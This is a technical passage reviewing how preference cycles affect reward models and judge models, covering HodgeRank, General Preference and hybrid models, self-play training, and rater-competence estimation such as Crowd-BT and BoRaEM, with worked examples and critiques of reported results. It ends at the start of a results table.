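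Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, for any group of at least three raters. They assume that each rater ranks all the responses without cycles or ties, and that the rankings are independent draws. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. Three raters can then rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 5.6 per cent. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, each with the same independent chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43 per cent. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7 per cent.

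If all rankings are equally likely, no response is better on average than any other. The more general version therefore gives each response a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those left in the same way, until all are ranked. If three responses have weights of 16, 4 and 1, the chance that three raters produce a cycle is 0.3 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for equal weights. The proof requires all weights to stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are. A large set must then contain many responses of similar quality, and cycles become likely somewhere among them.

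Liu and colleagues' assumptions support a narrower conclusion than their claim that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Under the weighted version, the probability that a random rater prefers one response to another equals the Bradley–Terry probability. If the weights differ, the whole population has no cycles, and a reward model can represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a limited number of raters happen to form an unusual majority. With a fixed set of responses, adding raters makes these cycles disappear.

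In the group divided between three rankings, by contrast, adding raters only confirms the cycle. How serious an obstacle this is for reward models therefore depends on whether real populations are divided in this way and how much the responses in the cycle differ. If the three responses are nearly equal, ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. If they represent different political or moral positions, the training procedure has to favour one or treat them as equal, and no majority supports either choice.

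### One judge with several orderings

A single judge model can produce cycles in the same way a divided group can. Suppose each call to the model follows one of the three rankings from the poem example, chosen at random. Over many calls, the model will prefer A to B two thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. A developer who keeps only the most common answer for each pair will record a cycle, even though every call followed a consistent ranking.

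Adding up three probabilities can test this explanation:

$$S = P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A)$$

Any single ranking agrees with one or two of these three preferences, so a mixture of rankings must give a total between 1 and 2. For three responses, every set of probabilities with a total in that range also comes from some mixture of rankings. The divided group has a total of exactly 2. The rater who switched between accuracy and clarity always cycles in the opposite direction, which gives a total of 0 that no mixture of rankings can explain.

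Uncertain scores can also produce cycles, because they can act as a mixture of rankings. Suppose a judge scores each response separately, giving A a 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, but A outscores B five times in nine, B outscores C five times in nine, and C outscores A five times in nine. Comparing averages gives a three-way tie, while preferring the response more likely to score higher gives a cycle. Wang and colleagues tried the second method on MT-Bench and found violations in at most 0.6 per cent of triads, so cycles of this kind seem rare in practice.

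A total between 1 and 2 does not prove that a judge mixes rankings, because chance error alone can produce totals in the same range. For example, Bradley–Terry scores one unit apart give a total of 1.58, but the more likely answers still follow a single order. If the more likely answers form a cycle instead, a mixture of rankings could explain a total between 1 and 2. If the total is outside that range, the judge's criteria must depend on which pair it sees. The test requires the judge's probabilities or many repeated answers for each pair, because a judge with a 60 per cent preference on each comparison and one with a 100 per cent preference produce the same list of winners.

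## Removing or modelling cycles

A developer who finds cycles in a set of comparisons can average them out, delete the judgements that cause them, or train a model that can represent them. Averaging and deletion treat cycles as noise. Modelling them as real preferences only makes sense if the raters would make the same choices again.

### Averaging cycles out

Every method that fits scores averages out cycles, usually without any sign of it. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes HodgeRank, a method based on geometry that also measures how much of the data the scores fail to explain.

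The method starts by drawing a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two responses that raters have compared. Each line carries a flow, whose direction shows which response raters preferred and whose size shows how strongly. Jiang and colleagues allow several measures of strength, including the log-odds that the Bradley–Terry model uses.

If the preferences came from scores, the flows around any closed loop would add up to zero, just as a walker on a circular route climbs as far as they descend. In a preference cycle, all the flows run in the same direction around the loop, so they can't add up to zero.

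Suppose raters prefer A to B 7 times in 10, B to C 7 times in 10, and C to A 6 times in 10. HodgeRank then works as follows:

1. Convert the results to log-odds, which gives flows of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.41.
2. Find the scores whose differences come closest to the flows by least squares. If the scores must add up to zero, A gets (0.85 − 0.41)/3, or 0.15. B gets 0 and C gets −0.15.
3. Subtract the differences between the scores from the flows. The remainder is the cyclic part.
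4. Square the flows and add them up, then do the same for the cyclic part, to see how much of the total is cyclic.

| Preference | Log-odds | Explained by the scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

The squared flows add up to 1.60, and the cyclic part accounts for 1.47 of that, or 92 per cent, so the scores mean very little. They imply that raters would prefer A to C 57 per cent of the time, but raters preferred C 60 per cent of the time. By contrast, in the earlier example of thirty comparisons, the cyclic part is less than 0.01 per cent of the total.

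Jiang and colleagues call the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Finding it takes little computation, because least squares only requires solving a set of linear equations. An alternative, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements, quickly becomes impractical as the number of responses grows.

### How to read the cyclic part

A large cyclic part can arise by chance. With ten comparisons per pair, the sum around the loop is 2.10, with a standard error of about 1.17. If the true sum were zero, a sum at least this far from zero would occur about 7 per cent of the time. With a hundred comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.37, and such a sum would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

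The cyclic share of the flow also rises with the number of responses, even when raters choose at random. Scores for $n$ responses have only $n-1$ degrees of freedom, while there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. On average, a share of $(n-2)/n$ of pure noise is therefore cyclic, which is 33 per cent for three responses, 80 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for fifty. A cyclic share of 80 per cent among ten responses might mean only that the raters could not tell them apart.

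The cyclic part can be large even when the preferences contain no cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that three equally spaced responses form a cycle only if the gap between neighbouring scores is less than half the cyclic part. In the example, the gap is 0.15 and half the cyclic part is 0.35, so there is a cycle. In the earlier case, 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, 80 per cent prefer B to C and 55 per cent prefer A to C. The majority preferences put A first, B second and C third, yet 57 per cent of the squared flow is cyclic. HodgeRank measures how badly the data fit any set of scores, so the cyclic part can be large for reasons other than a cycle.

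With three responses, the method can't show which judgement was wrong, because it spreads the misfit equally over the three pairs and correcting any one of them could remove the cycle. A wrong result is easier to find in a larger set. If raters compare every pair among ten responses equally often and one result is badly wrong, four fifths of the error stays on that pair, and each pair that shares a response with it gets a tenth. A developer could then ask raters to judge the suspicious pair again. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising absolute errors instead of squared errors, so that a few very wrong comparisons have less influence on the scores.

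### Local and global cycles

HodgeRank further splits the cyclic part into local cycles among three responses and global cycles around longer loops. When raters have compared every pair, every long cycle contains a cycle of three, so global cycles appear only when some comparisons are missing.

Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and prefer the first response each time. Nobody has compared A with C or B with D, so no group of three has been fully compared, and HodgeRank counts the whole cycle as global. If raters then compare A with C, they complete two groups of three, A-B-C and A-C-D. Whichever response they prefer, at least one of these groups forms a cycle, and HodgeRank counts the inconsistency as local.

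Jiang and colleagues suggest that the broad ranking survives when cycles are mostly local. For example, food lovers' combined preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. A developer could then trust a reward model to tell a good answer from a poor one, but not to choose between two good ones. Large global cycles are more worrying because they can put the top and bottom of the ranking in doubt.

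None of this helps with a typical reward-model dataset. If each prompt has only one pair of responses, the graph is a set of separate edges with no loops, so scores can match every flow exactly. HodgeRank's cyclic part is then zero, however careless or divided the raters are.

### Finding the cycles that matter

Even with full data, a list of inconsistent triads can make a small problem look large. Suppose the comparisons among ten responses fit a set of scores perfectly except for a single cycle among A, B and C. The 21 other triads that contain two of those three responses are then also inconsistent.

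Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of three-way cycles that explains the data. They estimate the cyclic part for every pair and use a statistical test to mark the pairs where it differs from zero. They then add to the model every triad with three marked pairs and test whether the model fits. If it doesn't, they add triads with two marked pairs and then, if needed, those with one. In the example, only A-B-C has three marked pairs, so the procedure adds the one cycle needed to explain the data and leaves out the other 21 triads.

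They prove that, given enough comparisons of every pair, the selected cycles will almost certainly account for the true cyclic part. Their model is designed for numerical outcomes, such as the margin of victory in a match, although they discuss extending it to wins and losses. Chatbot leaderboards have enough data for this kind of analysis (the one Sun and colleagues cite averages about 200 comparisons per pair), but datasets with one judgement per pair have far too little.

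### Deleting the judgements that cause cycles

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried deletion on data for training judge models. Developers often train a small judge model to copy a larger one, and the small model may learn the larger one's inconsistencies as well as its skill. The larger model in this study was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. For each question in AlpacaEval, it judged every pair of answers from 14 language models twice, with the order swapped.

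The filter treats each question separately:

1. Draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair. If the teacher changed its mind when the order changed, treat the pair as a tie and draw arrows both ways.
2. Find every group in which a chain of arrows leads from each response to every other. Graph theorists call this a strongly connected component. Any cycle lies inside one.
3. Count each response's wins. Within each component, throw away the original results and declare that the response with more wins is better. Equal numbers of wins make a tie.
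4. Keep only the original judgements that agree with the rebuilt results.

With the five responses from the earlier section, the filter discards three results to deal with one mistake. A beats everything, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. B, C, D and E form a strongly connected component, with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The filter rightly discards E's win over B, the only result that is out of order. But it also declares B and C tied and D and E tied, so it unnecessarily discards B's win over C and D's win over E, which were both between neighbours and consistent with the order.

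Filtering kept about 80 per cent of the teacher's judgements. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on either the full or the filtered data, then had it judge answers from seven other language models. They measured inconsistency by the share of responses that belong to a strongly connected component, excluding components made up entirely of ties. Across all combinations of five training sets and five test sets, filtering reduced this share from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reduction was similar, from about 60.6 to 48.1 per cent. The teacher's share was 68.0 per cent.

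These numbers measure something different from the lower cycle rates that other studies report for judge models. In the five-response example, only 20 per cent of triads are cycles, but 80 per cent of the responses belong to the component. A judge that is sensitive to the order of the responses also creates many ties, which help to join responses into components.

The team compared the filter with random deletion of 20 per cent of the data. When they tested each Qwen model on the type of question it had trained on, the average share was 59.9 per cent with all the data, 60.1 per cent after random deletion and 46.7 per cent after filtering. The improvement therefore comes from which judgements the filter removes, not from having fewer of them.

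It is less clear why removing cycles helps. When the teacher judged a pair differently in the two orders, the filter always removes at least one of the judgements, so it removes evidence of position bias along with cycles. It also tends to remove close pairs. A simpler filter that dropped every pair with conflicting verdicts might work as well, but the team did not test one. The benefit shrank when they allowed the judge to declare ties. Filtering then reduced the share by 3.6 to 6.3 points on four types of question and increased it by 2.7 points on the fifth.

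The judge model became much more consistent but hardly more accurate. Its average agreement with human raters rose from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent, equivalent to about four more questions on a test of about 650. Yu and colleagues did not report agreement with humans for the models trained after random deletion, so the gain may not come from the filter. The teacher was far less consistent than the filtered model but agreed with humans more often, 68.9 per cent of the time.

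A reward model benefits less from this kind of filter because its scores can't form cycles. Filtering could also distort the gaps between scores. In the five-response example, only E's win over B keeps the gaps among B, C, D and E finite under maximum likelihood. A reward model trained on the filtered data would probably become too confident. Like HodgeRank, the filter needs several responses to each prompt.

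### Representing cycles with vectors

A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a cycle. The most direct alternative is a network that takes two responses together and outputs the probability that raters prefer one over the other. But comparing every pair among 500 responses would take 124,750 runs of the network, while a reward model needs only 500. The network's prediction may also depend on the order in which the two responses are given.

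Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. Their network reads each response once and outputs a short list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, response $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order can't affect the preference. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $a$ as the score.

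The formula can also represent a cycle. Suppose the vectors all have length 1 and differ only in direction. The log-odds then equal the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. If A points to 0 degrees, B to 120 and C to 240, the log-odds are 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so raters would make each of those choices 70 per cent of the time.

The full model gives each response $k$ pairs of numbers and adds up the results:

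$$s(i \succ j \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\big)$$

The weights $\lambda_l(x)$ depend on the prompt $x$. One pair of numbers might come to represent accuracy and another pair might come to represent style, and the weights would let style matter more for a poem than for a tax question. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers the model can match any set of pairwise preferences.

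A drawback of this flexibility is that, without a single score, the choice between two responses can depend on which other responses are available. In the HodgeRank example, suppose a developer picks the response with the highest average chance of winning against A, B and C, counting a comparison with itself as a half. A averages 53 per cent, B 50 and C 47, so the developer picks A. If B had never been generated, the developer would pick C, which beats A 60 per cent of the time.

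### Separating scores from cycles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the General Preference Model has trouble when one excellent response beats every member of a cycle. This is certainly true when the model represents each response as a vector of two numbers. The excellent response can only beat vectors within the half-turn on one side of it, but the members of a cycle must spread around the whole circle.

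Four numbers are enough to solve this problem, two for the cycle and two for the excellent response's advantage. Huang and colleagues also claim that, however many numbers the model uses, there is some cycle it can't represent together with such a response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it only shows that one awkward arrangement of the cycle members' vectors is incompatible with an excellent response. The four-number solution in the same paper represents the same cycle with a different arrangement that easily allows one.

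Their alternative, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, gives each response an ordinary score $r$ as well as a vector:

$$s(i \succ j \mid x) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{scores}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{GPM}}(i \succ j \mid x)}_{\text{cycles}}$$

Here $s_{\text{GPM}}$ is the formula from the General Preference Model. The division is the same as HodgeRank's, except that a network learns both parts together from the comparisons. The model can represent the HodgeRank example exactly, with scores of 0.15, 0 and −0.15, vectors 120 degrees apart, and a weight of 0.81. An excellent response gets a score high enough to outweigh the cyclic part.

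The two parts are separate only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, some responses gain from the cyclic part in most comparisons, and it starts to act like a second score. Huang and colleagues checked this in a trained model and found an average vector of about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, which is far from zero given that each response's vector has length 1. They accept that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking, so its size in this model is not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

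### Whether modelling cycles improves accuracy

The clearest evidence for both models comes from cycles built by researchers. Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They chose sets of three responses and varied the quality that decided each pair, so that the preferences formed a cycle. The General Preference Model predicted these preferences with 100 per cent accuracy, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0 and 62.9 per cent. They liken the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which is a little harsh because no set of scores can get more than two of the three preferences in a cycle right.

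Huang and colleagues then added a fourth response that beat the other three. Their hybrid model learned to recognise the best response faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. The version with two numbers never learned the cycle. These experiments confirm that the models can learn cycles when they exist, but don't show that cycles are common enough in people's preferences for this to matter.

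On ordinary preference data the gains are much smaller. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 public comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers:

| Model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40% | 69.69% |
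| Hybrid, score plus 2 numbers | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, score plus 4 numbers | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The hybrid model's best results are 1.70 and 0.85 points above Bradley–Terry. Cycles probably don't explain these gains, because picking one right answer from four doesn't involve any, and an ordinary score can always put the right answer first. The vectors may instead give the network another way to learn the ranking, as the average vector suggests.

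Small design choices also changed the results by about as much as the hybrid model's lead. Huang and colleagues removed three features in turn: the weights that depend on the prompt, a limit on the size of the scores, and the rule that every vector has length 1. They ran twelve tests, covering both language models and both vector sizes. Results improved in three tests, and the changes ranged from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58. The best Llama result in the paper, 71.25 per cent, came from one of these tests.

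The paper emphasises its results on questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid model beat Bradley–Terry by 39.22 to 37.25 per cent with Gemma and by 74.51 to 73.53 per cent with Llama. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 102. If there were 102 such questions, the hybrid model got two more right with Gemma and one more with Llama.

The General Preference Model's original results should be treated with similar caution. On the first version of RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues reported 82.29 per cent for their best Gemma model and 74.85 per cent for Bradley–Terry, a lead of more than 7 points. When Huang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry on a version of the same dataset, it scored 79.76 per cent, only 1.2 points below their best General Preference Model at 80.99 per cent. Most of the difference between the two papers comes from the Bradley–Terry score,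 which suggests that the original baseline was poorly trained.

### Training a policy without scores

When preferences form a cycle, a developer can train the policy to win comparisons instead of earning high scores. In the simplest version, the developer picks a fixed opponent, such as the starting model, and rewards each response according to its chance of beating the opponent's responses. The result then depends on the opponent. In the HodgeRank example, the best reply to an opponent that always writes C is B, the best reply to B is A, and the best reply to A is C.

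Training towards a Nash equilibrium removes the dependence on one opponent. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against whichever opponent is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that raters prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from opponent $\pi'$. At the equilibrium, no opponent beats the policy more than half the time. If one response beats all the others, the policy always produces it. In the HodgeRank example, the policy produces A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent, and it wins half its comparisons against each of the three.

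Training on the fitted scores with no penalty for drift would instead produce a policy that always writes A, and an opponent that always wrote C would beat it 60 per cent of the time. The scores also rank B above C, while the equilibrium policy writes C twice as often as B because C usually beats A. It is unclear whether people want a chatbot that varies its answers like this. The variation seems harmless for poems, but on a moral question different users would get conflicting answers by chance.

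Developers can approach the equilibrium by having the policy compete with itself. In self-play preference optimization, or SPPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then changes the probability of each response $y$ according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

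where $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the policy starts by writing A, B and C equally often, A wins 53 per cent of the time and becomes more common. Once A makes up 80 per cent of responses and B and C 10 per cent each, C wins 56 per cent of the time and starts to recover.

The latest policy can keep circling in this way without settling. The mathematical guarantees in both papers therefore apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. The experiments ran for three rounds and tested each round's policy separately, so the guarantees don't cover those policies.

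Zhang and colleagues used self-play to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then measured its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in all twelve comparisons, but their answers were also longer. In the third round of one experiment, they averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for Bradley–Terry. After a correction for length, Bradley–Terry did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. Judge models often favour longer answers, so the corrected result is probably fairer.

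Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way. They also tried a schedule, called DSPPO, that gives the ordinary scores more weight than the cyclic part at first and then gradually evens out the weights. These are the results after three rounds, using preference models built from either Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length, Arena-Hard figures are plain win rates, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a judge model marks out of ten:

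| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 (Gemma / Llama) | Arena-Hard (Gemma / Llama) | MT-Bench (Gemma / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1% | 29.9% | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% / 40.6% | 40.9% / 43.7% | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% / 41.1% | 42.1% / 41.2% | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% / 40.6% | 43.6% / 44.6% | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.8% / 41.9% | 46.8% / 44.7% | 8.24 / 7.86 |

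The hybrid approach has a clear advantage with the Gemma preference model, but most of it disappears with the stronger Llama preference model. The hybrid model's AlpacaEval win rate without the schedule is the same as Bradley–Terry's to one decimal place, and its MT-Bench score with the schedule is lower than before training.

The schedule allows a rough test of whether the cyclic part is responsible for the gains. In round $t$ the ordinary scores get a weight of $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part gets $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. In the first round the weights are 2 and 0, so the policy trains on ordinary scores alone. It still reached 40.3 per cent on AlpacaEval with the Gemma preference model, compared with 39.7 per cent for the hybrid model with both parts and 37.4 per cent for Bradley–Terry. With the Llama preference model the figures were 39.8, 38.6 and 38.9 per cent, in the same order. On this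 benchmark, the first round went better without the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, the full hybrid model was ahead by 2.6 points with one preference model and behind by 0.3 with the other.

Even in the third round, the cyclic part has a weight of only 0.42, against 1.58 for the scores. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule to emphasise the cyclic part early, the final win rate with the Llama preference model fell from 41.9 to 38.7 per cent. They explain this by saying that the policy should learn simple things before subtle ones. The drop could also mean that the cyclic part carries little useful information. Training on the hybrid model's ordinary scores in all three rounds would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

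## Estimating each rater's competence

The Bradley–Terry model gives every rater's answer the same weight. If three raters prefer poem B to poem A and two prefer A, the model scores B 0.41 higher than A. But if the two who prefer A read carefully and the other three barely glance at the poems, A is probably better.

A developer can look for careless raters by including gold questions, which have known answers. Methods that estimate competence are designed to work without an answer key. They assume that careful raters agree with one another across many pairs, while careless raters don't consistently agree with anyone. The procedure first fits scores to all the answers, weighting every rater equally. It then checks how well each rater's answers match the scores, refits the scores with more weight on the raters who match them best, and repeats both steps until the scores and weights stabilise.

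### Two models of a poor rater

The best-known method is Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. They give each rater a probability $\eta$ of reporting the true preference, and assume that the rater otherwise reports the reverse. The true preference follows the Bradley–Terry model, so if A is ahead of B by $\Delta$,

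$$P(A \succ B) = \eta\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The main alternative multiplies the gap by a competence $\beta$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive this from Thurstone's account of judgement. All raters' impressions scatter around the same true scores, and raters whose impressions scatter less have a larger $\beta$. Gumbel noise gives the formula above, the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model. Normal noise gives a heterogeneous Thurstone model, with probability $\Phi(\beta\Delta/\sqrt{2})$. Other researchers call the logistic version the Boltzmann-rational model. Sun and colleagues used it to simulate raters, all with the same $\beta$.

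These are the chances that different raters prefer the better response:

| Gap in scores | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = −1 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 27% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 12% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 2% | 79% |
| 8 | over 99% | 88% | under 1% | 80% |

Crowd-BT caps the accuracy of a rater with η = 0.8 at 80 per cent, however easy the pair. That suits someone who often clicks the wrong button or skips the reading. In the β model, every rater with positive competence becomes almost perfect once the gap is large enough. That suits someone who reads with care but can't see fine differences. (Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time is the same as giving everyone an η of 0.95.)

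It is hard to tell a low β from a low η using only close pairs. With a gap of 2, a rater with β = 0.5 and a rater with η = 0.8 are both right 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 8, the first is right 98 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Real raters presumably have both problems to some degree, but estimating two numbers per rater takes more data than estimating one.

The models also react very differently to an answer that strongly contradicts the current scores. Suppose a rater prefers a response whose score is 6 points lower. If η is 0.8, Crowd-BT treats the answer as a false report and pulls the two scores together with a gradient of less than 0.01. In the model that uses β, a rater with β = 0.5 produces a gradient of 0.48, close to that rater's maximum of 0.5. An occasional misclick by an otherwise good rater therefore distorts the scores less under Crowd-BT.

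Both models allow for raters who do worse than chance. A spammer, who clicks at random to get paid quickly, has an η of 0.5 or a β of 0 and has no effect on the calculation. A rater with an η of 0 or a β of −1 reliably picks the worse response, perhaps after misreading the instructions. Once the model reverses these answers, they are as informative as a good rater's. Chen and colleagues criticised an earlier method for describing quality by the variance of a rater's noise, which can't be negative and so can't be used to distinguish spammers from raters who reliably pick the worse response. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing negative competence.

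Both approaches remain in use. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous models among its methods for combining raters' comparisons.

### How BoRaEM fits both at once

Scores and competences are hard to estimate jointly because the model multiplies them together. The likelihood can have several peaks, and an optimiser may stop at one that isn't the highest. The usual approach is to alternate between improving the scores with the competences fixed and improving the competences with the scores fixed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for the β model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. Its main technique is to replace the logistic curve with a parabola, so that each half of the problem can be solved exactly.

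Let $d$ be the winner's score minus the loser's in one comparison, and let $z = \beta d$. Each round goes as follows:

1. Calculate an auxiliary number for every comparison, $\kappa = \tanh(z/2)/(2z)$, or 1/4 if $z$ is zero. It is the average of a hidden random variable that follows a Pólya–Gamma distribution. With $\kappa$ held fixed, the comparison contributes $z/2 - \kappa z^2/2$ to the quantity that the algorithm maximises. This is a parabola with its peak at $z = 1/(2\kappa)$.
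2. Update each rater's competence to $\beta = \sum d \,/\, (2\sum \kappa d^2)$, adding up over that rater's comparisons.
3. Update all the scores by solving a set of linear equations, one per item. This is weighted least squares. Each comparison asks for a gap of $1/(2\kappa\beta)$ and has a weight of $\beta^2\kappa$.
4. Shift the scores so that they average zero, and rescale them so that their root-mean-square size is 1. Multiply the competences by whatever the scores were divided by.

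The algorithm alternates steps 2 and 3 several times before it recalculates $\kappa$. It stops when the likelihood barely improves.

The auxiliary numbers are easiest to follow with one pair and no rescaling or regularisation. Suppose a rater with β = 1 prefers A to B 8 times out of 10. At the start both scores are zero and every $\kappa$ is 1/4, so each vote contributes a target gap of 2 in favour of its winner. Eight targets of +2 and two of −2 average 1.20. Recalculating $\kappa$ at each new gap and solving again gives 1.34, then 1.37, and the sequence approaches 1.39, the ordinary Bradley–Terry answer of log(8/2). If β were 0.5, the same votes would imply a gap of 2.77, because a poor judge needs a larger difference in quality to be this consistent.

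The competence update gives most credit for getting large gaps right. Suppose A, B and C currently score 1, 0 and −1, every rater's competence starts at 0.8, and three raters have each judged all three pairs:

| Rater's answers | Sum of $d$ | New β | New β with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| B over A, rest correct | −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| C over A, rest correct | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

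The last column includes the prior that Shejole and colleagues use, which pulls uncertain competence estimates towards zero. With ten times as many answers in the same proportions, the prior has much less effect and the figures become 1.42, 0.71 and 0.

Two of these raters made one mistake each, but the one who put C over A gets a competence of zero because that rater's answers form a cycle. The score gaps around a cycle add up to zero, so any rater whose only answers form a single cycle gets the same result. The model doesn't distinguish a spammer from a rater who applied different criteria to different pairs.

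For the two poems, suppose we estimate from comparisons of other poems that the two raters who preferred A each have a competence of 1, and the three who preferred B each have a competence of 0.25. The fitted gap then changes from 0.41 in favour of B to 1.28 in favour of A.

An implementation of the algorithm has to update the scores before the competences. Shejole and colleagues list the updates in the opposite order and start all scores at zero. Every $d$ is then zero, so every competence becomes zero and the scores never move.

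They also prove that each update lands close to the best possible one, but the experiments are better evidence because the proof's conditions are far from practice. The proof assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Even a rater with β = 1 would then choose the better of the two most different items only 55 per cent of the time. The algorithm gives the scores a typical size of 1. The number of comparisons the proof needs also grows with the number of raters times the number of items. For the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons.

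### Which way up, and on what scale

The answers alone can't show whether a ranking is the right way up. Honest raters judging by one ranking would give the same answers as saboteurs judging by its reverse. In the model, negating every score and every competence leaves each product $\beta\Delta$ unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability. Crowd-BT has the same problem, because reversing the scores and replacing every $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ leaves its predictions unchanged.

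The starting values determine which of these two explanations the algorithms reach. Jin and colleagues start every competence at 1, Shejole and colleagues start at 0.8, and Chen and colleagues suggest starting with η = 1. The first scores then follow most of the votes, and the competences adjust to those scores. This amounts to assuming that most raters are trustworthy.

That assumption can fail by chance when data are scarce. Jin and colleagues simulated nine raters comparing 20 items, three of them highly accurate and six close to random. With about 76 comparisons per rater, the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.81 with the true ranking, and a standard deviation of 0.05 over 100 runs. When a third of the raters deliberately reversed their answers, the average fell to 0.71 and the standard deviation rose to 0.38. Since tau can't exceed 1, a spread that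 wide suggests that some runs roughly reversed the true ranking. With four times as many comparisons, the average was 0.93 and the problem disappeared.

This makes two of Shejole and colleagues' results puzzling. They report that BoRaEM performs identically whether competences start at a positive value or its negative, but the two starts should fit the data equally well and produce opposite rankings. In their main simulation, they draw competences evenly between −1 and 1, which leaves no trustworthy majority, yet their method ranks the items well. Both results would make sense if the evaluation corrected any reversed rankings, but the paper describes no such step.

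The β model does not fix the scale either. Doubling all the scores and halving all the competences changes no prediction, so the competences have only relative meaning, and BoRaEM rescales in every round. A rater with β = 1 still gets 12 per cent of pairs wrong at a gap of 2, and the update can easily produce values above 1, although Shejole and colleagues describe β = 1 as a perfect rater. Rescaling also hides how different the items are. Ten nearly identical responses end up with the same typical score as ten very different ones, and the raters who compared the similar responses look less competent instead. This is harmless for ranking but causes problems when training with a drift penalty.

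Crowd-BT avoids the scale problem because changing $\eta$ never has the same effect as stretching the gaps between scores. It does this by assuming that all raters perceive quality equally sharply and differ only in how often they report it correctly.

### Tests against known answers

Shejole and colleagues tested the methods on two real datasets. In the face-age data, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons of which of two people looked older, covering 9,150 photographs. In the reading data, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of which of two passages was harder to read, covering 472 passages. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the fitted scores put in the correct order, judged by people's real ages or by standard reading levels:

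| Method | Face age | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
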